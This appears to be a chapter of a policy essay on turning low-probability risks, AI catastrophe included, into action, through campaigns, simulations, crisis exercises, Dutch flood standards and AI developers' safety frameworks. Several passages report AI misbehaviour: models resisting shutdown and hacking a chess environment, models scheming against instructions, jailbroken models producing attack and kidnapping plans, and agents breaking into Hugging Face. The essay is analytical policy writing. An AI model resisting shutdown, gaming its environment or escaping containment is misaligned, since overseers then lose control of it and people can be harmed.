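The strategy that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend is the hardest case. They want stronger measures against AI risks, including extinction, and propose building support by talking about jobs and children. They suggest telling vivid stories of present harm, such as the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot, "regardless of how common they may be". They acknowledge that such stories can make people think these deaths are more common than they are.

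Leading with what an audience cares about is ordinary politics. A parent can support independent testing of AI models for her son's sake while someone else supports it for fear of extinction, and the testing might help with both concerns. But if a campaign used her anger about the chatbot on her son's phone to win a halt in the training of new models, that chatbot would stay exactly as it was, and she would have good reason to feel used. Campaigners could find out beforehand whether she would object by telling her what they want and why, and asking whether she still wants to sign.

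## Demonstrations, simulations and exercises

People buy insurance after a flood, although they could have read about the danger the year before. That suggests giving them some of the experience without the disaster. They could watch simulated outcomes, see what a real AI system does, or make decisions in an imaginary crisis. Researchers have tested simulations in controlled experiments, but most of the evidence about demonstrations and crisis exercises comes from organisers' reports and official inquiries.

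### Drawing outcomes instead of reading odds

Hogarth and Soyer (2011), in *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, gave people seven well-known probability puzzles. One was to estimate the chance that at least two people in a group share a birthday, which most people guess far too low (in a group of 23, it is about 51%). Participants answered with and without a simulator that showed one random outcome after another. After using it, even people who knew little statistics gave accurate answers, and many preferred it to a description. The same happened in a second experiment, where people interpreted a statistical analysis before making investment decisions.

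Hogarth and Soyer (2015), in *Communicating forecasts*, advise forecasters to give decision-makers a model they can run for themselves. This should help most when the description is hard to understand, and "a 10% chance" is easy to understand. A simulator might help more with figures that people tend to misjudge, such as the total risk over thirty years when the risk is 1% a year.

Sampling outcomes can also lead people to take more risk. In *The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays* (Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley, 2013), people divided money between a safe fund and a risky one. Some learned about the risky fund from numbers, some from a graph, some by sampling its returns, and some from a tool that combined all three. People who sampled returns or used the combined tool put more money in the risky fund. They thought a loss less likely and felt more confident, and they took similar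 risks when they invested again. Users of the combined tool were also better at recalling the fund's expected return and chance of loss, so the extra risk-taking doesn't seem to have come from misunderstanding the fund.

If a simulation showed a minister a random AI future each time she pressed a button, with a 10% chance of catastrophe each time, she would see about nine safe futures for every disaster. She might well come away calmer than she was after reading the 10% estimate. That would be an improvement if the estimate had alarmed her too much, but most people who build such tools aren't hoping to calm their users.

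### A flood in the living room

Virtual reality can show people what a disaster looks like as well as how often it happens. In *After the virtual flood*, Mol, Botzen and Blasch (2022) gave headsets to 108 people in an Amsterdam laboratory. The participants stacked sixteen virtual sandbags against a house, then watched from its dry living room as bins floated down the street. They then took a torch next door, where the neighbours had no sandbags, no power and a flooded living room.

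After seeing the virtual flood, participants played a game in which they owned a house for 25 years with a 1% chance of flooding each year. They could spend up to 15,000 units of the game's currency on protection. One randomly chosen player received 1% of their remaining balance in real money, so wasteful spending and flood damage both had a small real cost. A control group of 276 people played the same game online without seeing the flood.

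| | Control group | Just after the virtual flood | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 276 | 108 | 78 |
| Average spending on protection | 6,400 | 7,600 | 6,700 |
| Average number of flood measures reported at home | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.9 |

The virtual flood raised spending by about 0.2 standard deviations. Of those who experienced it, 14% spent nothing, compared with 25% of the control group. Four weeks later, their spending was no longer clearly different from the control group's, but it also wasn't clearly lower than in the laboratory. They had not installed more protection in their own homes.

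Even the first result is uncertain, because the control group stayed at home. Visiting a laboratory and wearing a headset for fifteen minutes might make people take a game more seriously, even without a simulated flood. Mol and colleagues recommend that future studies include a group who wear the headset but see no disaster. They also describe an earlier experiment in which people either experienced a virtual kitchen fire or read safety instructions, and could then spend their participation fee on a fire blanket. Virtual reality led to more precautions in that experiment too.

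Nearly half of the Amsterdam participants said the flood was less severe than they had expected, and they spent less than the others. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is only a hint. But it should worry anyone who wants to simulate an AI catastrophe, because viewers who find the simulation tame or silly may care less than before.

### Who chooses the frequencies

People rated a flood at their own home as more likely after seeing the simulation, even though it gave no evidence about how often floods happen. Everyone who put on the headset saw a flood, whereas a house with a 1% yearly risk has only a 22% chance of flooding in 25 years. Some of them seem to have mistaken a lesson about how bad a flood is for information about how likely one is.

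The maker of a flood simulator can check its frequencies against river records, but nobody can check an AI catastrophe simulator this way. A program that shows a catastrophe in one run out of ten would be just as convincing as one that shows it in one run out of a thousand, and after fifty runs a minister may forget that the frequency is somebody's opinion. The designer would also have to invent most of what people see, whereas engineers know roughly how high floodwater would rise in a Dutch living room.

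A demonstration of a real AI system avoids part of this because the behaviour actually happens, though the demonstrator still chooses the model, the task and the instructions. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, reported in 2025 that some models resisted shutdown and some cheated at chess by hacking the game environment. Major newspapers and broadcasters covered the results, and Palisade has briefed people in Washington.

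Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then reran the shutdown test with clearer instructions. When they told the models that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task, the models they tested complied. Palisade later found that some models still resisted under explicit instructions. A legislator who saw only the original result would have learned that models can resist shutdown, but not how often or under what conditions, which is much of what she needs to write a rule.

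### Lawmakers at the keyboard

On April 22, 2026, researchers from NCITE, a Department of Homeland Security counterterrorism centre, gave members of the US House of Representatives a closed-door demonstration of AI models without their usual safeguards. Members could try the models themselves. In NCITE research that reporters received during the briefing, an ordinary model refused to plan an attack on a public celebration, but a model whose ability to refuse had been disabled produced a plan. Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, asked one of the demonstration models how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer "in under three seconds", according to a Politico article reprinted in the committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026).

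Representative August Pfluger called the demonstration "really scary", and Andy Ogles, who chairs the cyber subcommittee, was struck by how easy most of the tools were to obtain. A photograph from NCITE (2026) shows Garbarino typing a prompt with a student's help while two colleagues watch. This is about as close as a legislator can safely get to experiencing the danger firsthand. But the model's answer shows only that it complied with the request. Members could not check whether the plans would work, or whether someone could have found the same information with a search engine. A specialist could address this during a demonstration by comparing the answers with ordinary search results.

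The members also saw people misusing AI, not AI escaping human control. This supports rules on models without safeguards, but is little evidence for or against a 10% chance of extinction. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of what members did next, depending on whether they attended. By early December, Congress still had not passed a binding law on the safety of the most capable models.

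CivAI is a nonprofit founded on the idea that live software gives people a more intuitive grasp of AI than research papers do. It has shown its demonstrations to legislative staff in California. One copied the voice and image of a state legislator named Lowenthal, who called the copies "strikingly accurate". Another generated fake news stories and posts saying that threats had closed polling stations on election day. The software engineers who present the demonstrations don't recommend specific policies, according to Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*.

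That may make CivAI more trustworthy, but research on fear appeals suggests that people respond better to a threat when they also hear what to do about it. According to CivAI's *Contact Us* page, it has given more than 100 briefings to civil society groups. That figure indicates how many people have watched, but not what they did afterwards.

The Center for AI Policy, which wanted legislation, brought research teams from 14 universities to a House office building in February 2025 to demonstrate advanced AI. The Center's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress* (2025) reports that the organiser was "confident" the event would help motivate legislation. But interest in a demonstration doesn't always extend to the remedy. Advocates who have briefed congressional staff say that raising a ban or pause on superintelligence research tends to bring blank stares and a quick end to the meeting.

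### Briefings in Westminster

The most detailed account of what happens after such meetings is *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025). It describes the first months of meetings held by Leticia García Martínez, an adviser at ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prohibit superintelligence. About 80–85% of the British parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes".

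She rarely needed to cite a probability. She began with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and let the parliamentarian read the list of scientists and chief executives who had signed it. She explained that developers train models instead of programming their behaviour line by line, and pointed out that bridges, medicines and aircraft must meet safety standards before anyone may use them. To illustrate loss of control, she used experiments in which models schemed against their developers' instructions, which a video by Apollo Research explains in under two minutes. She also brought opinion polls and press cuttings, which parliamentarians often asked to keep.

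In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recounts asking the lawmakers she briefed to support a public statement on extinction risk and binding regulation. Staffers and MPs had predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but one in three of the lawmakers did. Halfway through a later briefing, a parliamentarian stopped her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" After that, she raised practical next steps earlier in the conversation.

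By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, and the campaign had over 100 supporters. The first ten supporters were the hardest to persuade. Once there were 40 or 50, they introduced their colleagues, and meetings became easier to get. This resembles an availability cascade, except that the campaign was trying to start one. Each new signature made support look more respectable to the next MP, but added no evidence that the danger was real.

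Peers also held two debates on superintelligence in the House of Lords, and *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* credits the group's work with leading to them. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency, but two months later the House of Commons had not yet considered it. Sobel also introduced a private member's bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills very rarely become law.

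*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza), written by two members of an organisation that works with ControlAI, compares ControlAI's campaign with eight others. With about three people briefing politicians, ControlAI gained 125 signatories in the sixteen months to May 5, 2026. That is about 94 a year, compared with about 45 for Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature law. About 48.5% of previously uncommitted politicians signed after a meeting. But ControlAI's campaign has not yet produced a law, whereas the Friends of the Earth campaign in the same comparison ended with the Climate Change Act.

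Other campaigns are useful for comparing speed, but we can't use them to determine what these parliamentarians would have done without a briefing. Those who accept an invitation to discuss AI risk are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore it. García Martínez says that sexualised deepfakes and the pace of AI development also made MPs more interested. Her claim that the message was spreading "faster and faster" has not clearly held up, since Fortune still gave the total as more than 125 at the end of July, after the break-in at Hugging Face.

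ControlAI could easily have tested its briefings. A team of three can't meet everyone at once, so it could have drawn lots to decide which parliamentarians to approach first. Six months later, it could have compared the questions, speeches and votes of the parliamentarians it had approached with those of the parliamentarians still waiting.

### Playing through an AI race

Legislators at a briefing only listen, and for less than an hour. In a tabletop exercise, participants play the people who have to decide. Intelligence Rising, designed by Shahar Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher, James Fox and others, is one of the best-documented exercises on AI.

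Participants form teams that play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and leading AI companies. The game begins close to the present, and each round covers a year or two. Each team discusses its aims in private, negotiates with the others, and then chooses actions, such as passing a law, restricting chip exports or spying on a rival. It may keep some actions secret from everyone but the facilitator. It also decides which AI capabilities to research and how much effort to put into safety. The facilitator works out the results, often by rolling dice, and announces the new technologies and crises that open the next round. The game usually ends when a team builds AI powerful enough to transform the world, or when time runs out. Everyone then discusses what happened.

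*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. Races between teams made the simulated world less stable. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble maintaining them, and poor cybersecurity could undo a team's lead. Good outcomes generally needed cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete.

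These patterns reflect the game's design more than they predict the future. Its designers already thought that races were dangerous and wrote rules in which they could be, so it isn't surprising that players found the same. But the game can let people feel the pressure to continue. An official who plays a worried chief executive, and races anyway because she doesn't trust the players at the next table, has experienced the problem in the two-company example.

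Players of similar games sometimes report large effects. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, titled his account of playing a rogue AI *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (2025). But people who write about a game are probably those it affected most, and facilitators' impressions can't show how many of the other players changed anything at work. We have to look for that evidence in older exercises on other dangers, where a real disaster later tested what participants had done.

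### Hurricane Pam

In July 2004, more than 250 emergency officials met in Baton Rouge to respond to an imaginary hurricane called Pam. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) paid for the exercise. In the scenario, a slow storm with winds of 120 miles an hour pushed water over the levees and flooded New Orleans, and over a million people had to leave their homes. Thirteen months later, Hurricane Katrina flooded about 80% of the city.

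Pam predicted the flood accurately, but it assumed that water would flow over the levees, whereas in Katrina many of them broke. It also predicted more than 60,000 deaths, over thirty times the roughly 1,800 usually attributed to Katrina, though that error would have been a reason to do more.

The participants used the exercise to draft a plan by January 2005. Some of it worked during Katrina, when medical teams used the sites and procedures they had planned for treating evacuees. But much of the plan was unfinished when the hurricane struck, and a House committee concluded in *A Failure of Initiative* (2006) that officials had not fully implemented Pam's lessons. Senate investigators heard that one follow-up workshop had been delayed because FEMA couldn't find about $15,000 for travel.

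The most serious gap was transport for the roughly 100,000 people in New Orleans without cars, which was a well-known problem. In April 2005, Louisiana made its transport department responsible for evacuating people who needed transport, but the department's head later told Senate investigators that it had made no plans for this.

### Cygnus and Crimson Contagion

In October 2016, about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for an influenza pandemic in the United Kingdom. The scenario began in the outbreak's seventh week, with up to half the population expected to fall ill and 200,000 to 400,000 people expected to die. Ministers held mock emergency meetings. The exercise's report concluded that Britain's preparations were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic and listed 22 lessons. Care homes and home-care services, for example, could not have coped with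 the patients that hospitals planned to send them.

The government responded in 2017 by setting up a board of officials from the Cabinet Office and the health department to work through the problems. They drafted emergency legislation, which became the basis of the Coronavirus Act in March 2020. Many of the staff then moved to preparing for the possibility of leaving the European Union without a deal, and the board did not meet for about a year from late 2018. The official COVID-19 inquiry heard that the government had completed only eight of the 22 lessons by June 2020.

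Completing the rest would have had limited benefit, because Cygnus was about influenza and started in week seven, after the period when testing and tracing might have contained a new virus. An exercise can direct attention to the wrong version of a danger, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's large-pipe rules did before Three Mile Island.

The American exercise came much closer to the real event. Crimson Contagion, which the US health department ran from January to August 2019, simulated the spread of a flu virus that travellers brought back from China, with 110 million Americans infected and 586,000 killed. Participants from 12 states and many federal agencies found that they did not know who was in charge, lacked money for the response, and could not get enough masks or ventilators because American factories made too few.

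A draft report was ready in October, and doctors confirmed the first American case of COVID-19 in January. No government could have built a mask industry in those three months, but the shortage also arose because the government had never fully replaced the masks it distributed from the national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic. Agreeing on who was in charge did not depend on manufacturing, yet the White House moved leadership of the response from the health department to FEMA only in March 2020, when the virus was already spreading.

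All three exercises used vivid scenarios and involved officials who were in a position to act. Low salience during the exercises therefore can't explain why so many of the lessons were not fully implemented, though salience may have faded once the participants went back to work.

### What survived until the disaster

These exercises helped mostly through work that was finished before it was needed, such as Louisiana's medical procedures and Britain's draft law. The same was true of a South Korean exercise in December 2019, in which about two dozen disease specialists rehearsed their response to an unknown coronavirus from China and worked out how to test for it. They were using the method within weeks. South Korea had also reformed its health system after an outbreak of another coronavirus in 2015, so the exercise explains only part of the country's early success.

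| Feature | Evidence that it leads to action | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The exercise produces something ready to use | Medical procedures, a draft law and a virus test all helped in a real emergency | Moderate, though an unfinished plan could hardly have helped |
| Money and staff that other work can't take | Pam's follow-up stalled over travel costs, and Brexit took staff from the work after Cygnus | Moderate, because investigators traced the delays |
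| A named owner | Crimson Contagion found confusion about who was in charge, but Louisiana's transport department had a clear duty and made no plans | Weak, and clearly not sufficient alone |
| A deadline | None of the exercises tests it well; in a separate experiment, planning when and how to act led more people to sign petitions | Weak for governments |

Even a rating of "moderate" may be too high. These exercises are famous because a disaster followed and investigators looked for warnings that officials had missed. If officials had acted on an exercise's lessons, there might have been no inquiry. A fairer test would start with hundreds of reports from ordinary exercises, then check how many recommendations officials completed within two years, and whether they completed more of those that had an owner, a budget and a deadline.

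Organisers of AI games could run a better test. At the end of a randomly chosen half of their games, each player would write down one measure to take at work, who has to approve it, what it would cost and a date. The other games would end with the usual discussion. Six months later, someone would phone all the players and ask what they had done.

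## Rules that act when nobody is paying attention

A player who leaves a crisis game with a task and a date in her diary can do the task even if she no longer feels worried when the date comes, because she already decided to do it while the danger was on her mind. Companies and governments can also decide in advance what they will do if a danger reaches a certain level.

### Deciding before the moment comes

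Psychologists call this kind of plan, "if Y happens, I will do X", an implementation intention. The cyclist who left her helmet in the cupboard could have resolved, "If I pick up my keys, I will put on my helmet." The plan links the action to a cue, so that encountering the cue triggers the action (Gollwitzer and Oettingen, 2011).

Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, pooled 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants. People who made if-then plans did better at reaching their goals than people who only had the goal, by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. That gives a randomly chosen planner about a 68% chance of doing better than a randomly chosen non-planner. A later analysis of 642 tests found effects between 0.27 and 0.66 standard deviations, depending on the kind of outcome. An effect of 0.27 lowers the planner's chance to about 58%.

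Strengthening people's intentions often has only a modest effect on their behavior. Prestwich et al. (2015) describe an analysis of 47 experiments in which medium-to-large changes in intentions led to only small-to-medium changes in behavior.

If-then plans work best for people who badly want the goal. They should therefore suit an engineer who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and wants more tests but never gets round to them, while they would do little for a manager who doesn't want the tests. Either of them can also drop a plan she made for herself, because nobody else enforces it.

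An employer can make the plan for its staff. OpenAI announced one in August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face. On June 27, the staff on duty had looked at an alarm and decided they didn't need to stop the test. Under the new plan, the monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

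### How high to build a dike

The Netherlands has the best-known rule that ties spending to a small probability. Dutch engineers traditionally built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record. But in 1939, the engineer Wemelsfelder estimated how often the sea would exceed any given height, and a government committee appointed the next year concluded that floods had no practical upper limit. On February 1, 1953, the North Sea broke through the country's dikes in 67 places and killed more than 1,800 people.

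The probabilities were therefore available fourteen years before the disaster, though war and occupation took up five of those years. Engineers did not design dikes for a specified level of safety until after 1953, according to *Optimization Example*, a TU Delft textbook chapter.

The government then appointed the Delta Committee, which asked the mathematician David van Dantzig how high the dikes should be. Van Dantzig (1956), in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, treated this as an insurance problem. Higher dikes cost more to build but reduce the expected loss from floods, so the best height is the one at which the two add up to the least:

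total cost = F + c × (h − h₀) + P(h) × D / r

Here F is the fixed cost of starting work, c the cost of each extra metre, h the new height and h₀ the old one. P(h) is the chance that the sea rises above h in a given year, and D is the damage if it does. The rate r is the interest rate minus the growth in national wealth. Dividing by r converts the expected yearly loss into a single sum to set aside today.

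TU Delft gives the Committee's figures for South Holland. Raising the dikes cost a fixed 110 million guilders plus 40.1 million per metre. A flood would do 24.2 billion guilders of damage. The existing dikes were 3.25 metres high, and r was 1.5%. The chance of a flood halved with about every 23 centimetres of added height. The table applies the formula to five heights.

| Height of the dikes | Yearly chance of a flood | Building cost (million guilders) | Expected loss (million guilders) | Total (million guilders) |
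|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.25 m (no change) | 1 in 50 | 0 | 32,400 | 32,400 |
| 4.25 m | 1 in 1,000 | 150 | 1,560 | 1,710 |
| 5.00 m | 1 in 10,000 | 180 | 161 | 341 |
| 5.83 m | 1 in 125,000 | 213 | 13 | 226 |
| 6.50 m | 1 in 940,000 | 240 | 2 | 242 |

The total is lowest at 5.83 metres. Dutch politicians nevertheless chose a standard of 1 in 10,000, which by this formula costs 115 million guilders more in the long run. They expected the real chance of a flood to be lower than 1 in 10,000, because a dike might hold even when the water exceeded its design level.

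Van Dantzig did not think mathematics could settle the standard. He doubted that anyone could price human lives or the shock of a flood, and proposed multiplying the damage by a safety factor that the responsible authorities would have to choose. He also admitted that part of their decision was already hidden in the experts' choice of the other numbers.

### Sixty years in law

A 1958 law set the first flood protection standards for the Dutch coast, and others followed for the rivers. *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* (Kind, 2014) reports that the standards ranged from 1 in 10,000 a year around Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague to 1 in 1,250 along the upper Rhine and Meuse. It also explains that inspectors test the dikes periodically and that any dike that fails must be reinforced. An official can therefore approve this year's repairs without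 having to imagine a flood or remember the one in 1953. The government and regional water boards spend about 1.5 billion euros a year on flood protection.

However, people still had to enforce the rule and keep it up to date. In 1995, the rivers rose to the top of the dikes and more than 250,000 people had to leave their homes. Some river defences were below the legal standard, and the government did not start a crash programme to bring them up to it until then. By the early 2000s, the population had almost doubled since 1953 and the economy had grown fivefold, so a flood would do far more damage, but the permitted flood probabilities were much the same. An economist, Eijgenraam, also found a mistake in van Dantzig's solution nearly half a century after its publication.

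A more serious problem was that the rule only required dikes to withstand a certain water level, but dikes can also fail when water weakens the soil in or under them. TU Delft reports that a national risk analysis put the chance of failure for many river defences at around 1 in 100 a year, although engineers had designed them for water levels expected once in 1,250 years. Since 2017, the law has limited the probability of flooding itself.

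This time, no flood forced the change. In 2008, a second Delta Committee had recommended making every standard ten times stricter, at an estimated cost of 11.5 billion euros. *Economically Efficient Standards* showed that only three regions needed higher standards, which saved about 7.8 billion euros, and the government accepted its results as a basis for the new law. Creating the rule took a disaster, but after that the country had people whose job was to check and correct it.

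### The Astra designation

AI developers have written their own rules, mostly based on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development.

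In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. The threshold doesn't include a probability. Setting it required one judgment, that a model with these abilities would be too dangerous without further safeguards. After that, staff only have to test for the abilities.

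The framework also states what happens next. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development".

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, a conclusion it had come to the night before. It paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls. On September 1, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model. Among other things, Astra had broken out of a browser's protections and taken full control of a well-defended operating system, using flaws it had found itself. In the same announcement, the company judged its safeguards good enough for release.

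Taken literally, the framework seems to have required a complete halt in August. OpenAI could answer that it only suspected a Critical model at that point, and that the controls it then introduced were the missing standard. But in 2025 the company had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It announced a revision on August 18, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was still under way. OpenAI was therefore deciding what would be safe enough with the model already built and a release in view, which is what a rule made in advance is meant to prevent.

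Because of the threshold, OpenAI still asked a definite question about Astra, and it published the alarming answer within a day. It is hard to tell how much more the threshold achieved, because Astra approached it only 17 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, when attention was already high. In June 2025, OpenAI's models neared the High threshold for biology, and the company says it expanded its testing and security controls. No accident had prompted this, so it is better evidence that a threshold can work in quiet times, though it depends on the company's word.

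It is also unclear how good the safeguards have to be, because the framework requires only that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, called it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" even for the High level. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests designed to trick it, a large improvement on the previous model's 59%. But if each trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried 20 of them would have an 83% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards behind the refusals, so the true figure could be much lower. If the framework stated a required figure, outsiders could at least check whether OpenAI had met it.

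### A promise to pause, withdrawn

Anthropic adopted a similar policy in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Anthropic withdrew that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026.

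Anthropic gave two main reasons for narrowing its safety pledge. The industry had not reached the agreement about risks that the company had hoped for, and if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

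The phrase comes from the story of Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them. His plan worked because his crew tied him up and had orders to ignore him. Anthropic, however, could release itself from its promise whenever it liked. A critic can say that the promise lasted only until keeping it seemed to require a sacrifice, which is when a promise is supposed to matter.

Anthropic's argument may still be right, since a pause by one company might achieve little or even do harm. A rule that makes the world more dangerous is bad even if the company keeps it. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training that summer without having pledged to. But it could have foreseen the objection about competitors in 2023. If it had written the promise as "we will pause if the other leading developers do", it would have had less reason to withdraw it.

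Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does include regular risk reports, a safety roadmap, external review and an appendix of commitments concerning competitors. These make it easier to see what the company is doing, but finding that a risk is high does not commit anyone to stop.

### Can an unreliable probability carry a rule?

A more direct approach is to limit the risk itself, as Dutch law does. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung discussed this in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold might state that a model must not raise the chance of a given amount of criminal damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They considered such limits more principled than capability thresholds but harder to apply, because nobody could estimate the risks reliably. They therefore advised companies to choose a risk threshold first, use it to work out capability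 thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for day-to-day decisions. They thought regulators should eventually set the limits.

Suppose a regulator accepts at most a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance that criminals use a model to do $100 billion of damage, and experts estimate that a model with certain hacking skills would create a 2% chance without safeguards. The safeguards then have to remove at least 95% of the risk, since 5% of 2% is 1 in 1,000. Engineers can test for the skills and measure how many attacks the safeguards block, and nobody has to discuss the 2% again until the experts revise it.

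If the experts are wrong and the real chance is 20%, the safeguards would have to remove 99.5% of the risk. The Dutch figures were uncertain too. Wemelsfelder's estimate used 50 years of tide records, and van Dantzig extended the line to floods expected once in many thousands of years, though he conceded there were no grounds to assume it would hold. But guarding against error was cheap. If floods at every height were ten times as likely as the Committee thought, the best dike height would rise by only 76 centimetres, adding about 30 million guilders, or a seventh, to the building cost. When van Dantzig took the most pessimistic reasonable value for every uncertain number, he got 6.73 metres, against the roughly 6 metres he considered sufficient.

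A rule can therefore rely on a doubtful probability when the response comes in small steps and a safety margin is affordable, as with more monitoring or testing. A halt to development doesn't meet these conditions, because a small change in the estimate can trigger or cancel it at a cost of trillions. Nobody can yet say what it would cost to raise the share of attacks blocked from 95% to 99.5%, or whether it is possible.

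Most of what has followed relies on capabilities and procedures. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the companies' frameworks have been a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. The proposal is based on the "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls this standard an aspiration. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of development, and was holding back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

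### Inspectors, courts and insurers

OpenAI wrote the thresholds for Astra, built one of the main tests, ran it and judged the result. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. The framework provides for outside testing only when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it. This process can go wrong even if everyone is honest, because a team that has spent a year on a model will find it easy to read an ambiguous result as a pass.

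Mandatory audits, as in Illinois's SB 315, take some of that judgment away from the developer. But an auditor chosen and paid by the developer still has a reason to please it, so it would be better for a regulator to assign auditors. Auditors also need permission to look beyond the official checklist. The Dutch discovered how weak their river dikes were only when analysts studied how a dike could fail instead of checking its height. A similar surprise has already occurred in AI, when agents that were not running on a model OpenAI had designated as Critical broke into Hugging Face.

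Liability works without an inspector because a developer that has to pay for the damage its models do has a financial reason to prevent accidents, even if it doesn't find them frightening. Compulsory insurance would go further by making the probability of an accident part of the developer's budget. An insurer would have to charge at least the expected loss each year, so a safeguard that lowered the risk would also lower the premium, and the developer's finance department would notice the saving even if nobody there had thought about catastrophe.

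But insurers have no record of AI disasters from which to set the premium. A company worth $1 trillion also can't pay for a loss larger than that, and after an extinction there would be nobody to sue it. As a partial remedy, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages after a smaller accident to reflect the uninsurable disaster it could have become. The courts would then need to estimate how likely that disaster was, and the two sides would bring experts who disagree.

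### Who can loosen the rule

Companies can change their own policies quickly. Anthropic lists four versions of its policy that took effect between February 24 and May 26, 2026. Some revisions may well have been improvements, but outsiders who had relied on the February text had to check it again in April and twice more before June. A law that only obliges a company to follow its own policy has the same weakness, because the company can change the policy before doing something it prohibits.

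OpenAI's 2025 framework takes a better approach by stating in advance when the company could relax its safeguards because a competitor had released a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to confirm what the competitor had done, find that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the competitor. It would still judge most of this itself, but it would at least have to argue against conditions it wrote when it had no immediate reason to want an exception.

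Dutch flood standards are much harder to change. The project to update them began in 2006, and the new standards took effect in 2017. Eleven years is far too slow for AI. For example, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and designated Astra as Critical in September.

A legislature could write into law the duty to test models, the duty to stop when a model fails, and a budget for inspectors, and let a regulator set the tests. The regulator could tighten a test immediately, but before loosening one it would have to publish its reasons and wait six months, so that people who had stopped following the subject would have time to object.
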